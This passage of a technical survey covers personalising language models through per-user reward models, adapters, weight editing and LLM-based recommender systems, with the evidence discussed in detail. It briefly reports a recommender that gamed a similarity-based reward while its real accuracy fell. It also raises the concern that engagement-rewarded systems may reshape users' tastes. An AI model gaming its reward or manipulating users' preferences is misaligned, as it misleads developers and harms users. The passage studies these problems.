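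Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the learned rewards might range from 0 to 100 for one user and from 0 to 1 for another. A policy trained on both would mostly serve the first. Poddar and colleagues therefore bound the rewards, then train one policy that receives both $z$ and the situation, so switching users only requires switching vectors. Their motivating example is a robot that puts away dishes in a particular person's kitchen. VPL improved on earlier methods by 10–25% in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks with users whose preferences conflict.

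A personal reward can also steer a model without retraining it. The system samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward for this user. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranking model that chose among 64 answers beat the best of four general reward models on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on a measure of word overlap. But generating 64 answers to send one takes a lot of computation, and using the ranking model to guide a single answer recovered only a small part of the gain.

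### Descriptions that change with the request

People cannot read a vector, and it usually stays the same whatever the user is doing. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones at other times. Its reward model is a language model. For each request, it writes a persona of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores the candidate answers against them.

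Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, with access to both the user's past choices and their stated wishes. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives only a few past choices. The reward is 1 for scoring the user's chosen answer above the rejected one, plus up to 0.5 if the model's reasoning covers the user's explicit wishes, which it was not given. The last stage adds harder pairs.

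At test time, P-GenRM can write several sets of criteria for the same user and average the scores. The researchers also cluster users into 50 groups, so that the model can add scores based on the preferences of the most similar people. The table gives the share of choices that each reward model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%. All the reward models are built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The data come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, and PRISM, which pairs people's choices with their descriptions of themselves.

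| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry, no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Bradley–Terry with a written persona | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 sets of criteria plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Borrowing from similar users helped only in moderation. With 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly below P-GenRM with no borrowing. With similar users alone, and none of the user's own choices, it was 66.9% and 57.7%.

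Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on users with little history by having it rank answers from six language models. Its average correlation with a reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model about thirty times its size. This is weak evidence of an advantage with new users, because with only six answers to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation for one of the three subject areas would produce the same difference in the average.

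### Training on heterogeneous rewards

Even with good personal rewards, the training algorithm can work against minorities. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of that batch. Wang and colleagues, at Apple, replace the batch's average with the historical average for the user's preference group $p$:

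$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

$R_i$ is an answer's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards for that group. In an invented example, a group with unusual tastes has had an average reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model now produces three answers that score 0.45 and one that scores 0.49. All four score well above the group's past average, but GRPO would give the first three a value of −0.58 and discourage them, because they fall below the batch average. The personalised version gives them 1.5 and the best answer 1.9, so it reinforces all four.

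The researchers clustered 6,000 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pick the film each user watched next. Their method was 75.7% accurate, compared with 71.9% for GRPO and 75.3% for VPL. The gap between the best and worst groups was 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for VPL. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the method depends on good clusters. It also fits the model to groups rather than to individual users.

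The evidence from text generation is more uneven. On KGRec, a music-listening dataset, the word-overlap score for descriptions of a user's next track rose from 0.434 to 0.465. On Goodreads book reviews, it rose only from 0.608 to 0.614. The Goodreads dataset had no user profiles, so the "groups" were star ratings, which makes the result weak evidence about adapting to individuals.

DPO has a different difficulty, because it needs a rejected answer to set against each preferred one. A user's history usually contains only what they wrote. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, generate ten candidate answers and give each a utility $q$, its word overlap with the user's real text. They train on the pair with the highest value of

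$$\sigma(-\hat z)\,\big(q(y^+) - q(y^-)\big)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the margin by which the model already favours the better answer, relative to the reference model. The expression approximates how much one DPO update would raise the expected utility, assuming the gradients for different answers are about equally large and nearly at right angles. It is larger for pairs whose answers differ more in quality and that the model hasn't yet learned to rank. For example, a pair with a utility gap of 0.30 and a margin of 3 has a value of 0.014. A pair with a gap of only 0.10 that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −1, has a value of 0.073 and is therefore better to train on.

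They tested this on LLaMA 2, an old model with 7 billion parameters, using 50 users with long histories for each task. The scores are word overlap with what the user wrote:

| Task | One shared fine-tuned model | Separate adapter per user | DPO with a randomly sampled rejected answer | Gradient-aligned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.460 | 0.327 | 0.499 |
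| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.164 | 0.264 |
| Amazon books | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.386 |

Badly chosen pairs made the model worse than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four tasks, so the choice of pairs matters. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the method selects pairs by word overlap, which the test also measures. The method also trains one set of weights for everybody, and only the examples retrieved for the prompt are specific to the user.

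### Personal rewards against pooled ones

In the P-GenRM comparison, VPL, which is designed to use information about each user, predicted real people's choices less accurately than a pooled model that had no information about them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer satisfied a user's personal criteria and the other avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash, with no information about the user, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. Of the reward models trained for personalization, the best stayed below 68% and one was at chance.

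The second test put those models at a disadvantage because it had only one question per user, which left VPL without a series of comparisons to learn from. It also favored the general models. Human raters scored the rejected answers lower for helpfulness (about 4.4 out of 5, against 4.9 for the chosen ones), so a model could often pick the right answer without knowing anything about the user. The P-GenRM comparison is fairer, and it suggests that personal information works best when added to a strong general judge. A reward model that has to learn both good writing and individual taste from a small dataset tends to learn neither well.

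Reward models also don't reliably measure whether an answer suits a particular person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), models trained for this purpose correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, roughly the same as the better general-purpose models. The human raters agreed with one another only moderately and were rating on behalf of somebody else, which limits how well any single judge could do.

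### The user-diversity theorem

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) uses the model with shared features and a vector for each user to work out when personal rewards are learnable at a fast rate. Kang measures regret, which is the reward a user loses by getting the system's top-ranked answer instead of the one that is best for them.

By the theorem, if users' vectors are diverse enough, a simple system that always follows its current best estimate has total regret that stays bounded however long it runs. When the system learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the number needed to bring regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each tenfold reduction in regret takes the same number of extra comparisons. Without enough diversity, total regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log T$ for every learner in a broad class.

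"Diverse enough" means that the users' vectors together cover every direction in which an error about the features could change somebody's best answer. A sufficient condition is that the average of $\lambda_u \lambda_u^\top$ over all users is invertible. Suppose answers vary in brevity and humour, and two users have the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both care equally about the two qualities, so we can learn only the sum of the qualities from their choices. Every entry of the average matrix is 2.5, so it has no inverse. If the second user instead dislikes humour and has the vector (1, −1), the average is the identity matrix, and we can learn both qualities from the users' choices.

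Besides a finite set of users whose choices follow Bradley–Terry or its extension to longer lists, the theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the true rewards belong to a compact class, which roughly means that the possible rewards are bounded and vary continuously. The second is that every user's best answer to every prompt beats all the others by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption for language, where two answers may differ only by a comma. Kang defends it as a convention that ignores differences too small for anyone to notice.

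Kang's results seem to depend more on these assumptions than on the diversity condition, and the guarantee for a fixed set of comparisons relies on the assumptions alone. The assumptions also appear to imply diversity, because if two rewards in a compact class fit every user's choices almost equally well, the fixed margin means they must recommend the same answers. If so, the lower bound can apply only when the margin is relaxed. Kang's simulations do not settle this, because none of them includes a population without enough diversity. The main simulation has ten users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user, although most of the regret comes early.

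Developers who want to personalise a model should still collect comparisons from people who disagree, because a thousand similar annotators provide less information about the features than a few dissimilar ones. The same applies to user-specific facts. If nobody in the training population avoids peanuts, the features may not record which dishes contain them, and a new user's vector cannot supply that missing information.

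### An adapter for each user

Researchers usually build adapters by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. The system stores only $A$ and $B$ for each user and loads them when that person sends a request.

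Storage is a weak objection to giving each user an adapter. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, an adapter for two matrices in each of the 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters, or 8.4 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would take 8.4 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. A million full copies of the model would take about 13,500 terabytes.

Training takes more computation. Huang and colleagues measured an average of 13.6 seconds to train an adapter on a single preference. At that rate, training one adapter for each of a million users would take about 3,800 hours on one graphics processor, and the provider would have to repeat some of the work whenever people's tastes changed. Jin and colleagues dropped the per-user training step from one of the methods they compared because it required too much computation at scale.

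The benefits so far look modest. In experiments on users chosen for their long histories, giving each user a separate adapter raised word overlap by only 0.003 to 0.031 over one shared fine-tuned model. People with short histories are likely to gain less, because an adapter with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise a handful of examples without learning what they have in common. For example, an adapter trained on five cheerful emails may well use the same cheerful tone in a condolence letter.

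*Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAMELEON, a system designed to avoid both the training and the need for much data. It can start from as little as one item of a user's history. CHAMELEON prompts the model to describe the user's style and a neutral style, then generates sample answers in each. From these it finds two directions in the model's internal activations, one associated with the personal answers and one with the neutral ones. When the model runs, CHAMELEON leaves the weights unchanged but doubles the part of each activation that lies along the personal direction and removes the part along the neutral one.

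On film tagging, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 19.8% to 39.6%. But accuracy also reached 36.3% for new users with no history, for whom the system used directions derived from other people. Most of the improvement therefore came from something common to all users, probably because the model understood the task better. Zhang, Adila and colleagues also found that pooling users into a group worked better than treating them separately, as one would expect if individual histories are too short.

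### Editing one preference at a time

Model editing starts from a single statement. Huang and colleagues' approach, Personalization Editing, represents each preference as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$. An edit changes only the object, giving $(s, r, o^*)$. For someone who cycles, the subject is their hobby and the new object is "cycling". The system turns the triple into a question ("What's my hobby?") and changes the weights so that the model answers "cycling".

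An edit to one wording may not carry over to another, so the researchers expand each side of the triple into a cluster of nine expressions. Alternatives for "hobby" include "pastime", "interest" and "leisure activity". Those for "cycling" include "biking", "bike riding" and "spinning wheels", though the last is less plausible. Most of the benefit came from the first three expressions.

Several methods can make the change itself. One of the best known, ROME, treats a layer of the network as a lookup table. If $k$ is the internal vector for the subject and $v^*$ is the output that would produce the new answer, a simplified version of its update is

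$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. Masked fine-tuning (FT-M) instead trains the weights of a selected layer by gradient descent, counting only errors in the answer.

To test the edits, they built a benchmark called UPQA (User Preference Question Answering) from more than 1,000 synthetic preferences. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a direct question, a rephrased one, an implicit one ("What should I do this weekend?") and a request for a product recommendation. The table gives accuracy on a sample of 100 preferences for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the first three types:

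| Method | Direct | Rephrased | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in the prompt | 74% | 73% | 3% |
| Masked fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 100% | 99% | 89.7% |
| Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) | 38% | 39% | 36.3% |
| ROME | 98% | 26% | 4% |
| GRACE (edits stored in a codebook) | 100% | 0% | 3% |

The classic editing methods hardly work here beyond the exact question. The best method, a form of fine-tuning applied to one preference, took 0.22 seconds per edit, compared with 2 seconds for ROME. An ordinary adapter came close to it on Llama 3 but was much weaker on other models, scoring 54% on implicit questions for Qwen3 and 21% for OLMo 2.

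Prompting may work better than its low scores indicate. With the preference in the prompt, Qwen3 answered 80% of the rephrased questions correctly but only 30% of the direct ones, which should have been easier. Some of the failures may come from the format of the test, because the scoring first checks the answer for the expected words, which an edited model has learned to produce.

The test also doesn't check whether the model applies the preference too widely. A model that answers "cycling" when asked about a sister's hobby would not lose points. Scores for general knowledge and arithmetic changed by no more than about a point with masked fine-tuning, but those questions are unrelated to hobbies and wouldn't reveal this error.

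In one test item, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for Thai restaurants, and the researchers convert the allergy into an edit with the subject "restaurants" and the target "peanut-free". The edit handles this request, which a knowledge graph might miss. But the allergy also matters for recipes, groceries and birthday presents, and an edit tied to restaurants may not carry over to them. The measure used in the long conversations is also lenient. An answer passes if it shows awareness of the preference, so it could acknowledge the allergy, suggest a dish that contains peanuts, and still pass.

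### Many edits for one person

A user has more than one preference, and edits for different preferences can interfere with each other. When a ROME update edits a subject with internal vector $k$, it also shifts the output for a second subject with vector $k_2$ by $(v^* - Wk)$ multiplied by $(k \cdot k_2) / (k \cdot k)$. If the two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the second subject receives 80% of the change meant for the first.

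*PERSONAEDIT* (Huang, Chen and Yen, 2026) studied this with survey answers from 30 real people, using an editing method designed to protect existing knowledge. Editing 120 of a person's answers on one topic into the model improved accuracy on that person's other answers on the same topic for only three of ten people. Questions that look related to a human reader evidently don't always have similar representations inside the model.

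The system groups questions by the model's internal vectors, then edits the model to store the answers to the questions nearest the centre of each group. With 20 edits per person, this gave 38.2% accuracy on new questions, against 37.6% for a random selection, so the gain from careful selection is small. The number of edits mattered more. With 200 edits, accuracy was 44.7%, up from 33.4% for the unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The edited model reproduced about 89% of the answers it had been given, far above its accuracy on new questions.

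The unedited model did equally well, scoring 44.6%, when its prompt included the person's demographic details and three relevant past answers. Combining the edits with this prompt raised the score to 47.0% and gave better results than the prompt alone for 25 of the 30 people. This is decent evidence that weights and prompts can hold complementary information. However, GPT-5.4 scored 51.5% with only the prompt, so a provider with access to a stronger model would gain more by switching to it than by editing the weaker one.

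### Deletion and new base models

If a user's adapter or edits are in a separate file, deleting everything about that person is easy. Removing a single preference is harder. With VPL, the system can run the encoder again without the relevant comparisons. An adapter mixes all its training examples, so the provider has to retrain it on the remaining ones. The provider can undo an edit by saving the change to the weights and subtracting it later, but this can leave newer edits slightly wrong because each ROME update depends on the current value of $W$, which includes all earlier edits. Huang, Chen and Yen leave rollback, privacy and the build-up of interference to future work.

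A user whose allergy test turns out to have been wrong cannot read an edited model's weights to check that it no longer stores the allergy, so they can only ask it questions and judge from the answers.

Replacing the base model takes the most computing time, because the provider has to make every adapter and edit again. PersonaEdit needs about 25 hours of preparation on a high-end graphics processor for each base model, then two hours for every 200 edits. Moving a million users with 200 edits each to a new model would take two million hours, or about 228 years on one processor. Personal reward models can score a new model's answers without retraining, because they work on finished text.

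A provider can rebuild adapters and edits only if it has kept the choices or statements used to make them. It therefore has to store the user's data in readable form and protect both the data and the weights made from them.

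## Recommendation and the case for learning from behaviour

Profiles, adapters and edits all need evidence about the user, and so far most of it has come from what people say or which of two answers they pick. People who build recommender systems prefer to learn from what users do. Someone may sincerely ask for documentaries and then watch cooking videos every evening. Behaviour also reveals details that nobody would think to mention and few people could state, such as how long they like a video to be. Recording it takes no effort from the user, and it keeps up as tastes change. A purchase is a more serious choice than ticking a box on a form because it costs money.

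Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026) argue in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* that companion robots should learn from behaviour. Declared details such as age, language and preferred tone mostly place a person in a group, while a history of interactions is more likely to show what that individual likes. Behaviour can also provide a lot of data. *PushDualGen* (2026) describes a system that chooses video notifications for Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It learns from the clicks of nearly a billion users, which provide about 3.6 billion tokens of training data every day.

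The evidence is less clear on how badly people describe their tastes. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated interests with clicks for 698 users of a news app. Stated interests matched clicks better than chance, but covered only some of the categories users clicked most. People's descriptions of their tastes may therefore be incomplete rather than wrong. For example, someone who ticks politics and business might also read about football every morning, and only their clicks would show it.

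### How a language model becomes a recommender

The usual method turns a user's history into a prompt. If someone has bought a printer, paper and a label maker, the prompt lists these products in order and the model has to generate the next one. The shop's log already records what the person bought next, so annotators don't have to provide the right answer.

The model can refer to each item by its title, which lets it use what it learned in training about, for example, printers. Many systems instead use short learned codes called semantic IDs. To make one, a network turns the item's description into a vector, which the system then approximates in several steps, each using a codebook (a numbered list of reference vectors).

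Suppose the item's vector is (0.9, 0.3). The nearest entry in the first codebook is number 12, which is (1, 0), so the remainder is (−0.1, 0.3). The nearest entry to that in the second codebook is number 87, which is (0, 0.3). This leaves (−0.1, 0), which exactly matches entry 5 in the third codebook. The item's semantic ID is therefore 12-87-5. Items with similar content tend to share their first codes. Three codebooks of 256 entries each allow about 16.8 million different IDs.

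*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google adapted its Gemini language models to recommend YouTube videos in this way. The training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so some collaborative filtering happens before the recommender receives any user's data. In a simplified test, removing this step reduced how often the model's ten suggestions included the next video watched, from 14.4% to 12.6%.

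A language model has never seen these codes, so PLUM continues its pre-training on a mixture of watch histories and text about the videos, such as titles and captions. A comparison of four versions suggests that this stage matters more than general knowledge of language. With neither this stage nor general language pre-training, the model's ten suggestions included the next video 19% of the time. Starting from a pre-trained language model raised this to 23%, the extra stage alone to 27%, and the two together to 28%.

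The model generates an item's codes one at a time. For a history $x$ and an item $i$ with codes $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the probability of the item is

$$P(i \mid x) = P(c_1 \mid x)\; P(c_2 \mid x, c_1)\; P(c_3 \mid x, c_1, c_2)$$

A model that generates freely can produce an ID that belongs to no item. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard remedy, storing all valid IDs in a tree and blocking any next code that would leave it. If the only IDs that begin with 12 are 12-87-5 and 12-40-3, the model must follow 12 with 87 or 40. A beam search keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step and ends with a ranked list of real items. The same restriction works for item titles, one token at a time.

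Researchers test a recommender by hiding the next item in each user's history and checking where the recommender ranks it. The hit rate at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item is in the top ten. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also gives more credit the higher the item ranks. With one hidden item per user, it is the average over users of $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, counting zero for any item outside the top ten.

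Suppose the hidden items for three users are ranked 1st, 3rd and 12th. The hit rate is 2/3, or 0.67, and the NDCG is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. Moving the second user's item to first place would raise the NDCG to 0.67 without changing the hit rate. Neither measure gives credit for a suggestion that the person would have liked more than what they chose.

### Learning from rejected items

Early systems relied on prompting and instruction tuning. P5, from 2022, expressed recommendation tasks as text prompts for a single model, and TALLRec, from 2023, fine-tuned a language model on users' histories. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, show why fine-tuning replaced plain prompting. The table gives the share of cases in which each system picked the item that the person really chose next from a list of candidates:

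| System | Goodreads (books) | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without fine-tuning | 2.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Best traditional recommender | 41.7% | 26.2% | 38.6% |
| TALLRec | 49.8% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| S-DPO | 66.1% | 66.3% | 52.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model only the chosen item. S-DPO, the method that Chen, Tan and colleagues introduced, also shows it several items that the person did not choose. As in DPO, the model's implicit reward for an item $y$ is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. For a chosen item $y_w$ and a set $D$ of rejected items, the loss simplifies to

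$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{S\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp \hat r(x,y_w)}{\exp \hat r(x,y_w) + \sum_{y \in D} \exp \hat r(x,y)}\right]$$

The fraction is the estimated probability that the chosen item is preferred to all the rejected ones. With only one rejected item, the loss is the same as DPO's.

Suppose the chosen item has an implicit reward of 1 and three rejected items have rewards of 2, 0 and −1. The fraction is then 0.24. The update pushes the rejected items down in proportion to $\exp \hat r$. The first rejected item, which the model wrongly ranked first, receives 84% of the push, the second 11% and the third 4%.

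Using more than one rejected item improved accuracy moderately. With three rejected items, S-DPO picked the right item 64.8% of the time on LastFM and 52.6% on MovieLens, compared with 63.4% and 49.5% for DPO with one. S-DPO also takes less compute than running DPO on three separate pairs, because the model processes the chosen item once instead of three times.

### Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation

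S-DPO draws its rejected items at random, and a random item is usually easy to rule out. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), Tan, Chen and colleagues take the wrong answers from the model itself. Their method, ReRe, repeats four steps:

1. For each history, the model generates 16 different items by a beam search restricted to real titles.
2. An item earns a reward of 1 if it is exactly what the person chose next, and 0 otherwise.
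3. Each wrong item also receives a penalty, which is larger if the model ranked the item higher.
4. GRPO makes items with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The penalty for a wrong item in position $\rho$ is proportional to $1/\log(\rho+1)$, scaled so that the penalties add up to 1. If there were only four candidates and the right one came second, the wrong ones in first, third and fourth place would receive −0.52, −0.26 and −0.22.

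The candidates come from the current model, so they remain plausible as the model improves. Beam search helps because ordinary sampling tends to produce the same few items repeatedly. On a dataset of industrial products from Amazon, switching to beam search raised NDCG at 10 from 0.104 to 0.122.

The choice of reward mattered even more. Tan and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for recommending items that were similar in meaning to the right one, or that a traditional recommender scored highly. Accuracy fell to about a third of its former level while these rewards kept rising, so the model had found ways to earn the reward without making good recommendations.

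The table gives NDCG at 10 on three datasets:

| Method | Amazon toys | Amazon industrial | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, a traditional recommender | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| S-DPO | 0.058 | 0.108 | 0.023 |
| Best earlier method | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| ReRe, without earlier fine-tuning | 0.076 | 0.126 | 0.021 |
| ReRe, after fine-tuning | 0.068 | 0.111 | 0.027 |

Tan and colleagues report improvements of 27%, 12% and 9% on the three datasets, averaged over several measures. On Yelp, ReRe had to start from a fine-tuned model, probably because the original model contained little information about local businesses. Even the best version did not include the user's next item in its first ten suggestions for 83–95% of users.

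Chen, Yang and colleagues found a drawback of this kind of training when they used a very similar reward on models that generate semantic IDs. On a dataset of office products, NDCG at 10 rose from 11.6% to 12.6%, but the share of users' next items that appeared in the first 500 suggestions fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. This loss matters because many shops use the model only to find a few hundred candidates, which another system then ranks.

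The loss comes from the data. The log contains only one next item per user, and training treats every other candidate as wrong, even though not buying something is poor evidence of not wanting it. Black ink is a plausible suggestion for almost anyone who has bought a printer, so the model generates it often. Most of those people bought something else next, and each time training lowers ink's ranking, including for similar users who do want it. Chen, Yang and colleagues added a term that preserves the earlier model's ordering of items outside the generated group. This recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 lost percentage points and kept the gain at the top of the list.

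### Results from live systems

YouTube uses PLUM to find candidate videos. In the live test, Google added PLUM's suggestions to the existing pool and gave the comparison group the same number of extra suggestions from its best older model. PLUM raised the click-through rate of recommendation panels by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts. Google's measure of satisfaction rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

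According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), a change of 0.1% in time spent in the app is statistically significant at Kuaishou. Compared with the existing system, OneRec's own top suggestions raised this time by only 0.01% on the main app and 0.06% on its lighter version. When a separate reward model selected from OneRec's suggestions, the gains were 0.54% and 1.24%, so a good reward model improved the generator's results here, as it does in personalization.

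Yi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation*. They ran their system, HERO, there for 15 days in September and October 2026. The value of sales was 3.4% higher than with the earlier generative recommender (95% confidence interval 0.8–6.1%) and 25.3% higher than with a traditional one. HERO is a small six-layer network, not a general language model, so its success is stronger evidence for generating item codes than for using a language model's knowledge of the world.

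### When a stated fact should override behaviour

Behaviour misleads a recommender when the reason for an action matters. If a man with a peanut allergy buys peanut butter every week for his children, a recommender that relies on his purchase history will predict that he wants peanut snacks. A customer who buys one present for a friend's toddler may see toy recommendations for weeks. If one person watches horror films and another watches cartoons on the same account, their combined history matches neither of them. One sentence from the user would correct each of these mistakes, but more clicks might not.

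These statements should affect the system in different ways. A gift should count in the current search but stay out of the buyer's own history, while a shared account needs a separate history for each person. An allergy should remove products that contain the allergen, not just lower their scores. The tree of valid items offers a simple way to do this, because a model cannot generate a product whose branch the system has removed, but it works only if the shop's ingredient data are correct.

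Training alone gives weaker protection. *SafeCRS* (Hao and Xu, 2026) studies conversational recommenders based on language models, which can infer a trauma trigger or phobia from what the user says and still recommend something that conflicts with it. Its training method rewards the model for good recommendations and for respecting these sensitivities. This reduced violations by up to 96.5% compared with the recommender that otherwise gave the best suggestions, but even a few remaining violations are too many for a user with a severe allergy.

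*RealWorldShop* (2026) instructs its shopping agent to track hard constraints, soft preferences and negotiable wishes separately. The agent must also remember which products the user rejected and why, and notice when a change in requirements rules out a candidate. *Shopping Companion* (2026) has its agent search the user's past conversations for relevant preferences before answering a product query.

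Amazon uses both kinds of evidence in Alexa for Shopping, which replaced its Rufus assistant in May 2026. Amazon says the service combines a customer's shopping history with personal information from Alexa+, its general assistant. GeekWire reports that customers can ask what information the assistant has about them and update details such as family members, pets and dietary needs.

Amazon has also partly addressed the problems of gifts and shared accounts. PPC Land describes a text box where customers can say who they shop for. A parent who has mentioned two sporty sons, aged 5 and 8, can then get suggestions suited to the boys' ages. *Amazon's Alexa can now manage shopping lists, subscriptions, and check refund status* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that the company added gift lists in October 2026, among more than 100 new functions. According to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*, the assistant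 keeps context for the logged-in profile, so it can tell household members apart only if they use their own profiles.

With an allergy, it matters how strictly the assistant applies what it remembers. Amazon says the assistant "considers" such details when it generates answers and search results. This is a weaker promise than excluding unsafe products, so a customer with a peanut allergy would still need to read the label.

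### Clicks and considered wishes

Critics object that people often click on things they don't value. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from less reliable sources. They rated a feed they had put together for a fictional person as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement.

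The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have one. Choosing for a fictional person may also encourage participants to pick what someone ought to read. The study does show that people can have a considered view of their feed that their clicks don't reveal.

Recommender researchers can reply that this calls for better behavioural signals, since nobody could rate every post they see. YouTube, for example, selects PLUM's training examples using signals of satisfaction as well as engagement. Clicks can also be more deliberate than critics assume. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that people consciously change their behaviour to influence what a feed shows them. Someone who skips a tempting video to avoid getting more like it is expressing a considered preference. But this undermines the claim that learning from behaviour requires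 no effort from users, because they have to think about how each click will affect the feed.

Even a genuine click is limited evidence of what a user prefers. The news app in Park's study recorded that a user had opened an article, but not whether they read it. Clicks are also better evidence of what will catch someone's attention in the moment than of what they would choose after thinking about it.

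### Popular items

Training can also favour items that are already popular, which is bad for people with unusual tastes. Yi and colleagues explain how this happens in on-policy distillation, where a student model generates item codes and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for them. The teacher tends to favour the codes of popular items. The student therefore generates more of these in the next round, and it gets less training on unpopular items because it rarely generates their codes.

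HERO uses two teachers, one trained mainly on popular items and one mainly on unpopular ones. The item the person chose determines which teacher the student learns from. If that item is unpopular, the student also trains on the item's full code, even if the student would not have generated that code. On past data from the 1688 marketplace, standard distillation raised the share of page views where a clicked item was among the first 240 suggestions from 57.4% to 57.9%, but the share for unpopular items stayed at 53.0%. HERO raised the overall share to 58.2% and the share for unpopular items to 54.2%. In the live test, it also increased how often people saw and clicked on unpopular products.

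PLUM also suggests that this bias can be avoided. It spread 95% of what it showed people across 2.6 times as many different long videos as YouTube's older model did, and 13 times as many Shorts. A language-model recommender can evidently show a wider range of items than the system it is added to, if its developers train it well and measure variety as well as accuracy.

### Changing the tastes it measures

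A recommender also influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose someone likes crime series and comedies equally and clicks on one suggestion in ten of either kind. If the system happens to suggest 60 crime series and 40 comedies, it records six clicks for crime and four for comedy. If it divides its next suggestions in the same proportion, the imbalance continues, although the person has no preference between the two. If it favours crime more strongly than that, the imbalance grows.

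Dividing clicks by the number of suggestions fixes this example, since both rates are 10%. It doesn't help if the suggestions change the person's taste. Someone who sees crime series every evening may come to like them more, and the click log would look much the same as if the system had discovered an existing taste. Kim and colleagues raise a related concern about social media, where algorithms treat engagement as endorsement and then amplify similar content.

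One reply is that every adviser changes people's tastes, including a friend who lends books, and a recommender that never changed them would be dull. People also find things for themselves. In Park's study, about 11% of clicks were on articles in that day's logged list of recommendations, although the other ways of reaching articles included headline pages and notifications, which the app also controls.

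The objection is stronger when a system is rewarded for what users do far in the future. A system rewarded for months of use could increase its reward by making the user fonder of whatever keeps them watching, while one rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by changing what the user will like next month. This incentive doesn't show that anyone's tastes have changed. To test whether they have, a platform could randomly vary what similar users see, then later check their clicks and ask them about their tastes.

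### The platform's own interests

The company that runs a recommender decides what counts as success. Alibaba judged HERO by sales, and Kuaishou judged OneRec mainly by time spent in the app. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on a later Kuaishou system, reports extra revenue of hundreds of millions of yuan a year. The choice of reward also affects what users get. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training with a reward model mainly increased interactions such as likes, while training on direct user feedback mainly increased time in the app.

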